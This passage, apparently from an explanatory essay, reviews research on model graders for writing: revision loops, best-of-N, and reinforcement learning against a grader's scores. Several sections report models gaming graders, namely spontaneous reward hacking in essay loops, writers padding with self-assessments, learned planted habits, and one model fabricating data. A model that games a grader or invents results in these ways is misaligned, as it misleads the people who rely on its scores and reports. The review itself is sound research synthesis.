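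*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between panel members' errors. For panels of copies of one Qwen3 model, it was 0.94 to 0.97, so the extra votes added almost no new information. For MiniMax models, it was about 0.7. At that correlation, averaging 14 votes reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.4 independent votes.

In Sun and colleagues' panel, a majority vote of the best three graders beat the best single grader by only about a percentage point but, more promisingly, at least one grader gave the right verdict on 99% of the recordings. The minority is therefore often right when the majority is wrong. But a lone objection can also be a mistake, and it is hard to know when to believe one.

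### The grader as a veto on prose

A veto uses the part of a grader's judgement that the evidence supports best. It also lets the writer keep the original if every draft fails, which ranking can't do.

The 95% in the invented example assumes that both tests are perfect. Suppose instead that the grader catches only 25% of broken drafts and wrongly discards 4% of the others, while the second test catches 70% of ornate drafts and wrongly discards 10% of plain ones. A surviving draft would then be plain about 66% of the time, which is better than the 57% from reversing the grader but far below 95%. Generating more drafts wouldn't change the 66%, because a veto doesn't rank the survivors, whereas the reversed grader gets worse with every draft after the third.

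The second test has to do most of the filtering, and it must detect something the grader doesn't penalise. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an example from mathematics, in which a reward model placed a long, wrong answer in the top 0.2% of the answers it had scored, apparently because the answer looked thorough. A second score, which measures how far an answer departs from good answers the system has already processed, marked it down, probably because the answer ignored the required format. That method might not help much with prose. The chat register is the style most familiar to a model, so a test for unfamiliar text would probably let it through and might discard a good but unusual sentence. A test for the register itself is more promising, and the pipeline that Kirchner built after abandoning his grader included one.

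No one has yet measured these error rates for a grader choosing between versions of a paragraph. Jain and colleagues studied comments on code, which an expert can judge right or wrong, and they leave open whether their results apply to more subjective tasks. Graders may not be lenient with all writing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research in which models graded essays more harshly than people did and took off marks for small errors that human graders overlooked. Such a grader would reject good paragraphs over trivial slips, and far fewer than 86% of its rejections would be correct. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) treats both error rates as unknown for each new task and estimates them from a small set of outputs that people have labelled. A writer who wants to rely on a grader's rejections needs both rates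 for the kind of text being graded.

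## What happens to a text that is revised again and again for a grader?

A revision loop changes the text instead of only rejecting drafts, as a veto does, and each round starts from the result of the last. If the grader gives higher scores to a feature that readers dislike, each round can add a little more of it.

### Climbing a score

A revision loop is a form of hill-climbing, a search method that makes small changes and keeps the ones that raise a score. Strict loops discard any revision that scores lower, while others keep every revision and rely on the grader's comments to raise the score. Either way, the score reflects both the quality of the text and the grader's bias, so the loop can raise it by improving the text or by catering to that bias.

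Suppose a draft has three faults. In each round, the writer model fixes one fault, if any remain, and adds one flourish, such as an aphorism or a dramatic last line. The grader adds 1 point for each fix and 0.3 points for each flourish. Readers also add 1 point for each fix, but they subtract 0.2 points for each flourish.

| Round | Faults fixed | Flourishes added | Grader's gain | Readers' gain |
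|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

The text improves for the first three rounds, by both the grader's scores and readers' judgments. By then its faults have been fixed, and each further round only adds a flourish. Readers like the fifth version less than the third, though still more than the original. At this rate of decline, it would take 15 rounds to lose all the improvement.

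A draft with no faults does worse. Readers rate it 0.2 lower after the first round, while the grader rates it 0.3 higher. So the same loop can improve a poor draft but make a good one worse, and a carefully edited paragraph is closer to the good draft.

The score never falls, so it doesn't show when to stop revising. The gain per round is a clue, because it drops from 1.3 to 0.3 once the faults are gone. Gains often shrink like this in real loops too, but that can also mean the remaining faults are harder to fix.

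### Twenty-three college essays

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compared a model grader's scores with human ratings after each round of revision. They started with 23 personal essays for college applications, from a 2019 collection that predates chatbots. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, was both the grader and the writer, with different instructions for each role. In each of five rounds, the grader gave written feedback and scores from 1 to 10, and the writer then revised the essay. The rubric covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style.

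The researchers paid 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities to apply the same rubric. Three of them rated each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run, so no rater could give an essay credit for having improved.

With GPT-3.5, the grader and the raters gave the original essays similar scores. The grader's scores then rose well above the raters', and in the last round the raters' scores fell while the grader's stayed high. This is over-optimisation, or reward hacking, which means raising a score so far that the quality it was meant to measure stops improving or declines. Researchers mostly study it in training, where the score is used to change the model, but here only the essays changed.

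In one sample run from the paper, a student describes leading a school choral speaking team and ends with a joke: "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?" After feedback from the grader that the text needed deeper reflection, the writer model followed the joke with two sentences about trust, inspiration and "an environment of motivation and collaboration". The grader raised the depth score from 7 to 9. In the next round the writer model returned the text unchanged, but the grader lowered depth to 8 and details from 9 to 7, so some of the movement in these scores is evidently noise.

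GPT-4 did better. Its scores were also higher than the raters' in the middle rounds, but the raters' scores were rising again by the end.

### Why the history of the loop mattered

Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each essay without the earlier drafts and feedback. For GPT-3.5, these scores stayed close to the raters'. By this measure, the model judged single essays reasonably well, and the inflation came from grading inside the revision loop.

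To find out why, the researchers let the grader and the writer each see either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the grader's scores diverged from the raters', and more so with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Sharing the same history seems to matter more than how long the history is, because an unequal pair sees more rounds in total than a pair that each see one.

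Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of one model, reading the same conversation, misread the rubric in the same way, so the writer makes changes that the grader mistakes for improvements. A grader may also give credit when it sees that the writer followed its advice, as in the choral speaking essay, though this doesn't explain why unequal histories helped. With only 23 essays in each setting, a gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real.

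The finding casts some doubt on scores from other revision loops. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* reports that the Editor's scores rose every round, but the Editor's later prompts included its previous evaluation and asked whether the new story was an improvement. Scoring each version in a new conversation is an easy precaution, but it can't remove a bias the grader had from the start.

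With GPT-3.5, grammar and punctuation were the only part of the rubric on which the raters' scores kept rising along with the grader's. On depth, details and style, the raters saw no further improvement after the first round, or saw the essays get worse in the last few rounds. This is probably because a revision either corrects a grammatical error or doesn't, and once the errors are gone there are no more points to gain. Depth is much easier to imitate, for instance by adding two sentences that state a lesson.

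### Smoother translations of the wrong sentence

Translation allows a stricter test, because a reference translation shows what the text should mean. In their paper *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models translate from Yoruba, Igbo, Armenian and Javanese into English, then criticise and revise their own work for up to ten rounds. The loop accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation.

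A graduate student marked 50 examples of the Yoruba translations from before the first revision and after the tenth. GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.1 points and its final ones by 14.6. Gemini's overrating rose from 9.6 points to 17.6. The student found no measurable improvement in the translations. One annotator's marks are weak evidence, but an automatic comparison with the reference translations gave the same result.

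In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. Its first version described "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". After two revisions, the translation read "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". GPT-4's score for its own translation had risen from −11 to a perfect 0, but the human score was still −11. Across the rounds, the models improved the translations on an automatic measure of fluency and understandability, but did not make them more accurate.

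The loop worked much better when the feedback came from a tool with access to the reference translation. The tool marked where the errors were and how serious they were, but never supplied the right wording. GPT-4 corrected the rats to four-month-old mice in two rounds, so it could evidently fix the errors once they were marked. An essay has no reference version, but a person who marks its faults can do the same job.

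Xu and colleagues also asked three models to put another system's translations into their own words, with no instruction to improve them. The paraphrases were less accurate than the translations, but the models overrated them more. A grader can therefore overrate a rewrite simply because it is closer to the grader's own style.

### Do newer models do the same?

None of these studies repeats the essay experiment on 2026 models with human raters. Alexander (2026) ran a similar loop on a different task in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each wrote projects with code and a short paper, and graded their own and one another's work. The grader applied a 26-item rubric, and the writer revised twice.

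The average score rose by 13 percentage points after the first revision and by 5 after the second. When a grader scored the same final version three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average, and about half of the changes in the last round were within the grader's noise. Meanwhile, the median length of the papers grew from about 3,600 words to 3,900 and then 4,300.

Xu and colleagues found that models overrate their own work, but this now seems to be a problem mainly for weaker models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own final projects 37 points higher than the other graders did, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored its own 23 points higher. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol scored their own work 7 and 3 points lower than the other graders did, partly because they grade all work strictly.

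The two strongest writers did not improve on the rubric's prose item. Opus 5.5 went from 97% to 96% of the available marks, and GPT-6 Sol stayed at 94%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 71% to 87%. This fits the invented example, in which a revision loop helps as long as there are faults to fix.

A loop can only fix faults that the grader penalises, though. Alexander planted seven errors, one at a time, in a project that scored 95% without them. Invented data lowered the average score to 14%, but a false main finding in the headline lowered it only to 92%, and naming the wrong source for the data only to 93%. A writer model that revises for such scores gains little by correcting a false claim like the one in Kirchner's winning paragraph.

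More rounds also give the writer model more chances to do damage. Of 294 revisions, 26 broke a project that had previously run. In one case, the grader had given a score of 99% and made a single comment, on the discussion section. The writer model rewrote that section, corrupted two formatting commands, and used up its remaining steps trying to repair them. The score fell to 89%.

Results from other revision loops in 2026 are mixed. *HLER* (2026) describes a system that writes economics papers and revises them for a model reviewer. Across 12 runs, the reviewer's average score rose from 4.8 to 5.9 and then to 6.3 out of 10. The clarity score rose by 2.1 points and the novelty score by only 0.3, as one would expect if revision mostly changes how a paper presents its ideas.

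*LLM Review* (2026) is evidence that a grader's scores don't always diverge from readers' judgments. In this creative-writing system, most of the grader's scores peaked after three rounds, and human ratings of the finished stories differed from the grader's by less than 0.02 points on average, on a five-point scale. A small Llama model wrote the stories, and its drafts may have had many real faults to fix.

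### Papers that model reviewers kept sending back

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated a conference at which models both revised and reviewed the papers. They started with 100 human-written ICLR submissions and a set of model-written papers on the same topics. Three model reviewers scored each paper out of 10, and any paper that averaged below 6 went back for revision, for up to six rounds in all.

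The first revision raised the average score of the rejected human-written papers from 5.66 to 6.02, and that of the rejected model-written papers from 5.79 to 6.09. By the third round, the reviewers had accepted every model-written paper. After five revisions, 5% of the human-written papers were still rejected, including one that the real ICLR had accepted. Li and colleagues found that the reviewers tended to mark down human-written papers on negative subjects such as bias, risk and limitations.

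Some of the rise in scores may not be due to the revisions. The researchers revised only low-scoring papers, and because the reviews were noisy, some of these had probably scored low by chance. Reviewing the same papers again without changes would also have raised their average score.

Reviewers of 22 model papers raised 174 issues that a change to the text could fix. People who checked the revised papers found that the revisions had improved on 81 of those issues, fewer than half.

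Wording alone also raised scores. When Li and colleagues had a model polish 40% of the text of human papers while keeping the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This 0.25 increase is about two thirds of the 0.36 increase for human papers that were fully revised in response to reviews. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of papers, but much of the increase in a model reviewer's score after revision could come from polish.

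Human judges didn't share the reviewers' overall preference. Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs of papers where the model paper had the largest lead over the human one, and asked people which paper in each pair was better. The judges chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the model paper 33.3%. The model papers also reported results that a model had predicted, because nobody had run the experiments.

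### Rewriting flattens text even without a grader

Much of what people dislike in heavily revised text could come from the rewriting itself. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrite 300 personal stories once, with no score. The stories came from sources such as Reddit and recordings of people talking, and averaged 244 words.

All three models changed all 13 measured features of style in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while a measure of vocabulary diversity rose by 53% and the number of commas by 67%. The share of stories containing a dash rose from 26% to 72%. Phrases such as "looking back" became more common, and words such as "because" became less common. In the typical rewrite, the narrator has already drawn the lesson, like the student in the revised choral speaking essay.

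The stories also became more alike. Claude reduced the variation between them on 78% of 58 stylistic features. Van Nuenen also tried to match each rewrite to its source by its patterns of letters and word lengths. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing. These figures would mean more with a comparison to stories lightly edited by a person, which might also be hard to match.

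Perplexity fell for all three models, most of all for GPT-5.4, even though the vocabulary became richer. A text can use more different words and still be easier for a model to predict if each word is likely in its context.

The word "improve" in the prompt made almost no difference. The average change was 1.11 standard deviations when van Nuenen asked the models to improve a story and 1.16 when he asked them only to rewrite it. Asking them to keep the author's voice reduced the change by 32%, to 0.76. The models then added fewer emotion words and fewer long words, but they still tended to cut first-person pronouns almost as much.

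*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models changed the arguments of essays they revised. The researchers used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. Each student had received comments from an expert and revised the essay themselves. Three models then revised the same first drafts using the same comments, so the researchers could compare the models' revisions directly with the students'.

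The models' revisions changed the essays' meaning more than the students' did, and mostly in the same direction, while the students' small changes went in many directions. The models' versions ended up in a region of the researchers' map of meaning that no human essay occupied. This happened even when the models were asked for minimal edits or only for grammar corrections. When asked for minimal edits, they still cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

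A student argued that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. When asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which contradicts the conclusion. It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready but removed the "perhaps".

van Nuenen's rewrites appeared to keep their meaning, with an average similarity to the originals of 0.84 to 0.90 on an automatic scale where unrelated texts scored 0.22. Such a measure can easily miss a reversal like Claude Haiku's, because the two sentences share a subject and most of their words.

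Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who relied heavily on a model were 68.9% more likely to be neutral than essays by people without one. The heavy users chose to rely on it, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with. They rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied as the other writers were with theirs.

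Neither study asked readers which version they preferred, so flatter doesn't automatically mean worse.

### What the score adds

Repeated rewriting affects a text even without a grader. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) describes chains in which each model rewrote the previous model's text. Biases too small to notice in one rewrite built up over the chain and moved texts towards common end points. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), texts that a model paraphrased over and over settled into a repeating cycle of versions, and switching models or prompts barely disturbed the cycle. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports repeating cycles when the model always chose its most probable next word, though in other conditions the texts could keep changing.

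Pan and colleagues did not test what happens when the model rewrites essays five times without being given scores, so repeated rewriting alone could have caused the drop in the raters' marks. Their experiment does show that the grader did not detect the drop.

For comparison, Alexander had the writer models revise their first projects twice more, with the same time and tools but no scores or comments. The table gives average scores from the six models other than the writer.

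| Writer | First version | Revised without feedback | Revised with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93 | 93 | 94 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 90 | 92 | 93 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77 | 78 | 87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63 | 81 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62 | 70 | 71 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 14 | 31 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 8 | 45 |

The writers other than Haiku made about two thirds of their average gain without any feedback. Haiku needed the grader because it had been making up its data, which earned a zero, and it rarely stopped until feedback pointed this out. The grader's comments added only one point for the two best writers. However, all the writers had the rubric throughout, so even those without feedback could write to raise their scores.

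The evidence suggests that a grader often reinforces the drift toward blander text, although it could in principle counteract it by marking down each blander version. Rewriting makes text more predictable and its vocabulary more varied, and several graders in earlier studies scored such text higher. When the writer model tends to make the changes that the grader is biased toward, the loop keeps changes that a careful editor would undo.

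In an extreme case from February 2026, someone published six short stories online and presented them as close to the best that AI could then write. Each had gone through hundreds of edits, ratings, comparisons and debates by a panel of leading models. Other models that took no part in the editing also rated the stories highly. One reader objected that they had the style of model prose in a bad way, and asked what "best" was supposed to mean. The creator replied that models treat stories of this kind as the pinnacle. The editing may not be the only cause of the problem, because each story also had to include ten required elements, which the creator thought almost never leads to fiction that people enjoy. One reader's complaint is weaker evidence than a blind test, but the high ratings from outside models are also weak evidence of quality if those models share the panel's preferences.

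## What happens when the grader's score trains the writer model?

Training on the grader's score changes the writer model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely it is to write each next word. The model can then come to use features the grader rewards in anything it writes, including ungraded texts. A revision loop doesn't change the weights, so the grader's flawed preferences affect only the texts that go through the loop. After training, going back to an earlier draft doesn't fix the problem, because the same model writes the next draft.

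### One step of training

Most of the projects below use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation, or a close variant. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe how a step works:

1. The writer model receives a prompt and writes a group of texts, often 16.
2. The grader scores each text.
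3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each text's score.
4. It adjusts the weights so that texts above the average become slightly more likely and texts below it slightly less likely.

Suppose 16 drafts are equally good and four of them end with an aphorism. The grader gives 7.4 to those four and 7 to the others, so the average is 7.1. Each draft with an aphorism is 0.3 above the average and each plain draft is 0.1 below it, so the training step makes aphorisms a little more common. After many steps, every draft may end with one. The scores are then all equal, so the grader's preference has no further effect, but nothing pushes the model back towards plain endings.

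Each training adjustment applies to the whole text, including sentences that didn't affect the score. If high-scoring drafts happen to contain a certain phrase, the writer model will use it more often, even if the phrase didn't affect the score. Training can't reward a feature that never appears in a draft.

Baldo and colleagues trained their model for 200 steps of 512 texts each, about 100,000 texts in total. A bias too small to notice in one comparison can have a large effect over that many texts.

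### The over-optimisation curve

Researchers had often seen models trained too hard on a score, but they had rarely measured the effect because human judgements are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of texts. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, then optimised a writer model against the proxies. They could check every result against the gold score at almost no cost.

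The horizontal axis of their curve shows how far the optimised model has moved from the starting model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is zero when the two models give every text the same probability, and it grows as the optimised model produces more texts that the starting model would rarely have written. On the vertical axis, the proxy score keeps rising with distance, while the gold score rises at first and then falls.

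If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score well:

- best-of-N selection: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation cancels them. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N selection and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

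For best-of-N selection, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 0.8 for five drafts. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at a divergence of 4, or about 150 drafts, which is more than most people generate. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each step starts from the model the previous step produced. Distances aren't directly comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning had to move much further for the same improvement. It also eventually reached a higher peak.

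The fall in the gold score must come from something other than random error in the proxy, such as a feature that the proxy overrates and that training makes more common. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent bell-curve noise, choosing texts with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score on average, only more slowly. *POLARIS* (2026), a paper on training small models to write long stories, adds that a reward model can become outdated as the writer model's texts drift away from those the reward model learned from.

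Gao and colleagues used models that are small by today's standards, general instructions instead of literary prompts, and no human readers. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that later work found the same rise-and-fall curve in methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model.

The early rise also depends on the proxy having learned to agree with the gold model about ordinary texts. A grader that ranks worse ordinary drafts above better ones, as Kirchner's seemed to, could make the text worse from the first step.

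### What the trained models wrote

In *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1* (2025), a LessWrong user called agg trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write jokes, using GPT-4.1's scores as the reward. When GPT-4.1 scored the jokes only on how funny they were, Qwen kept repeating well-known ones. After agg added a rubric that also rewarded originality, scores rose steadily, and the jokes turned into strings of absurdities, often with a "bonus joke" at the end. One joke with a tiny alien spaceship in its bonus got 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality.

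A later prompt again used a single score for funniness, and one of the top-scoring jokes was about a timeshare in hell. The score curves looked healthy in both runs, but the author noticed the problem by reading the jokes.

Better instructions might have helped, but not reliably. One commenter showed a joke to Claude 3.7, which gave it 6 out of 10. When told that many jokes would follow and that some were bad, Claude lowered the score to 3. Another commenter tried the same thing, and Claude pointed out that the joke was disjointed but still gave it a 7.

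*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for Chinese writing twice from the same starting point, with a different grader each time. One was a reward model that scored each text alone. The other was a pairwise grader that wrote a critique before scoring two texts. This grader compared each draft with one picked at random from the same group, and the draft earned +1 if it won and −1 otherwise.

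The model trained on the reward model's scores wrote long answers and added explanations of how well they met the request. These explanations made up 22% of its average response, compared with 4% for the model trained with the pairwise grader. Some of its answers also degenerated into gibberish. Yet it had the highest score of any model in the comparison, 8.87, on WritingBench, a public benchmark that relies on a model grader. The researchers also used a separate reward model, built from human judgements of answers to their test prompts. On that measure, the model trained on reward scores got 2.83, against 3.84 for the model trained with the pairwise grader.

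Before the training runs, the pairwise grader had agreed with human preferences less often than the reward model, on 57.5% of one set of creative-writing pairs compared with 64.7%. So a grader's accuracy on existing pairs may be a poor guide to how well it will train a writer model. But the two runs also used different training procedures, so the better result may not be due entirely to the grader. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues started from a model that could already write well and asked people to compare the results on 166 prompts. People preferred the pairwise-trained version on 28 prompts and the other version on 18, a lead that could be due to chance. They saw no difference on the remaining 120.

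Baldo and colleagues trained a Qwen model to write short stories, using a reward model that had learned from people's preferences between stories. The reward model's scores for the stories kept rising, but the writer model's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark, also graded by a model, peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the end. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

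The reward model never scored the reasoning that the writer model wrote before each story, but habits spread there too. The share of this reasoning that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, grew from 1% to 59%.

All the stories contain the word "galactic", which is a problem even though the word doesn't make any single story bad. A grader that reads one story at a time can't detect this repetition. People who read many texts by the same model, such as the experts in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study, can detect it.

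To catch such habits, Baldo and colleagues had a larger model, GLM 5.2, read 32 samples every five steps and describe bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. Another model then deducted points from any text that showed them. For stories, GLM 5.2 listed 16 habits, including characters exchanging profound-sounding lines that contradicted each other, opponents changing their minds after one short speech, and unnecessary sentimental epilogues. Several of the habits were forms of padding. With the deductions, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5.

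Correcting the reward model in advance worked less well. In a parallel experiment with counselling replies, the researchers retrained the reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs in which the worse reply showed a known habit, then trained the writer model again. The reward model's score rose, but the benchmark score eventually fell, and most of the habits in the writer model's replies were new.

### Do models pass their taste on to other models?

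Heilig found that GPT models give high marks to literary-sounding nonsense. He suspects that GPT-5 has a literary style because OpenAI trained it on such marks, so it learned to write text that other models rate highly instead of text that people can follow. In The Star, he also called for discussion of what happens when developers try to give AI human-like aesthetic judgement.

His tests show that graders with this preference exist, but not that OpenAI used one to train GPT-5. Outsiders can't check because the company hasn't published the details. GPT-5 and its graders could also share a preference because they learned from similar texts and similar human raters.

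The general mechanism has better support. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with a deliberately biased grader. The grader scored answers against a rubric and added a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a blessing or praise of the answer itself. The researchers tracked the score with and without the bonus during training.

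In six of eight runs, the model learned the planted habit, and its total score kept rising while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. In the other two runs, the model did not learn the habit, probably because its answers rarely showed it to begin with. Among the six, the model generally learned a habit sooner if it accompanied good answers more often early in training.

A preference deliberately added to the reward can also affect other kinds of writing. A model trained on health questions with a bonus for self-praise scored 3.3 on a general writing benchmark. The same model scored 4.1 when trained on those questions without the bonus, and 4.5 before either training run.

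Wang and colleagues showed that a grader's taste can pass to a writer model, but they used a 4-billion-parameter model and crude tastes, so their results don't show how often this happens with subtler tastes. They also didn't test the next step in Heilig's chain, in which the trained model becomes a grader and passes the taste on again.

### Training on rubrics that favour expert writing

If the grader's preferences are the problem, developers can try to change them before training begins. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a 2026 paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues did this with rubrics.

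The researchers first tested ordinary graders. They removed a section from each of a set of well-written computer science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of similar length. The same two models then compared the replacements with the originals, and preferred the replacements 64% to 85% of the time. With rubrics from a standard prompt that GPT-5.6 had written, the replacements scored higher every time. The prompt tended to produce checklists of the paper's claims and results, so a section scored well for restating the whole paper, most of which the human authors had deliberately left out of that section.

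The researchers then searched for a better prompt for writing rubrics. They used the rubrics from each candidate prompt to score expert passages and a model's attempts at the same passages, then compared the scores. Another model, Kimi K2.6, examined the cases where the machine text still scored higher and revised the prompt to favor the expert text "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". On held-out papers, the machine text initially scored 4.2 points higher than the expert text. After five rounds, the expert text scored 2.8 points higher, mostly because the machine text's scores had dropped. The new rubrics rewarded economy, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose.

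A rubric could produce such a gap just by detecting human authorship. To check this, Li and colleagues compared human papers of different quality with GPT-5.6's text. The best-written papers outscored it by 1.39 points and the worst by only 0.37, so the scores depend on more than authorship. But the quality ratings came from a model grader, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which had also chosen the 13 papers used to develop the rubrics. The story rubrics had a more independent basis because they drew on books by winners of prizes such as the Pulitzer and the Nobel.

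The researchers used the new rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, with a much larger Qwen model as the grader. For paper sections, they then wrote a second set of rubrics targeting the trained model's remaining faults and trained it again. After the first round, the model scored 11.0 on the first rubrics, on a scale where the expert text scores 10, but its score on the second set had fallen from 10.4 before training to 7.0. Training had removed some faults and introduced others that the first rubrics didn't cover. The second round brought the score back to 10.4.

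For the final results, GPT-5.6 replaced the Qwen grader, so a quirk of the Qwen family is less likely to explain the gains.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Story continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

Changing the grader doesn't remove a bias in the rubrics. For stories and Wikipedia sections, GPT-5.6 applied rubrics from the same prompts that had guided the training. The results for papers are stronger because they include a third set of rubrics that the model had never trained on. The model's score on those rose from 8.4 to 9.6, level with Claude Opus 5.5. On Wikipedia sections, GPT-5.6 was grading its own text, which may have raised its score, though it didn't come first on the other two tasks.

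The researchers also compared text from the trained and untrained models blind, and preferred the trained model's 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 times to 1 on story continuations. Those margins are too wide to be chance, though the judges knew which faults the training was meant to fix. The tests show that the method improved a mid-sized model, but not that readers would choose its text over an expert's, because the judges never compared the two.

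Training also changed features of the writing that the rubrics barely measured. In the stories, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. When the researchers added a reward from a short program that compared features such as sentence length and punctuation with those of the human text, the average fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

The results depended on the grader as well as the rubrics. Four models used the new rubrics to compare expert text with text by Muse Spark 1.1. All four scored the expert text higher on paper sections, and three also did so on stories and Wikipedia sections. The weakest grader, Qwen3.5-27B, scored the machine text higher by 0.55 points on stories and 0.39 on Wikipedia sections, even though the researchers had built the rubrics to favour expert writing. Because of that design, the scores don't show which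 text any of the graders would prefer by default.

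## Which grader designs lead to text that readers prefer?

Developers have tried several ways to build a grader that doesn't push text towards slop. They usually report how often the grader agrees with human raters about existing texts. That figure can mislead. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, training with the less accurate grader produced the better writer model. A more direct test is to use the grader to shape or choose a text, then ask readers which version they prefer without telling them where each came from. Only some of the designs below have been tested this way.

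### A list of tells and a panel of critics

*On Slop* describes how Kirchner replaced his grader with two others after it picked a worse paragraph. He thinks the word "slop" conflates problems of style with problems of thinking, so each new grader handles one of them. For style, an ordinary program counts how many words and patterns typical of chat models ("tells") from a fixed list appear in a paragraph. For thinking, he uses a panel of model critics, each of which follows a strict rubric and reports only one kind of fault.

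Three rules connect these graders to the writer model:

- When the panel flags a sentence, the writer model gets detailed feedback and tries to rewrite that sentence.
- If the rewrite raises the count of tells, the program rejects it and the writer model tries again.
- The critics narrow their focus as the draft improves.

The program uses the two graders only to reject edits, never to pick a winner. This is safer because a fallible grader identifies bad text more reliably than good text. According to Kirchner, the number of serious faults is usually at or near zero after six rounds, though the critics almost always still find minor ones.

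The pipeline's version of the Schwarzenegger paragraph is about 130 words, longer than the original but shorter than the best-of-five winner. It opens with "Being elite in any one domain is rare", states the product rule, lists the abilities involved, and answers the objection that these abilities tend to go together. It leaves out the "puzzle", the description of the product rule as "brutal", the dramatic last line, and the false claim about correlations.

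The pipeline still flagged one phrase, in which traits "see" their tails come apart, because traits can't see. It missed two additions that appear in neither the original paragraph nor the bullet points Kirchner had extracted from it. The new paragraph puts the chance of one person having all the abilities "orders of magnitude" below one in eight billion, without a calculation, and adds real estate and business sense. A critic that compared the draft with the bullet points could have caught both additions.

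Kirchner then ran a blind test on 40 other paragraphs, comparing the pipeline's version with a single rewrite by a leading model and with the human original. He clearly preferred the pipeline's version to the single rewrite, and chose it over the human text about half the time. He was the only rater and recognised some of the originals, and with only 40 paragraphs the test could have missed a moderate preference in either direction. The test also can't show how much of the gain over the single rewrite came from the tells, the critics or the extra rounds. In Alexander's experiment, extra rounds improved most models' work even without feedback.

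The pipeline needs no labelled data, but someone has to write the list and the rubrics. It also needs strong models run at high effort, or the critics miss a lot. Kirchner spent about $300 on these experiments in a month.

Kirchner called the resulting prose "a bit flat" and said he could add character later. The design probably causes this, since every rule removes or blocks something and none rewards a well-chosen phrase or a good example. His own post contains about 11 tells per thousand words, though some are in the sloppy paragraphs it quotes. A loop that drives the count to zero is therefore likely to remove some phrases that readers wouldn't have minded.

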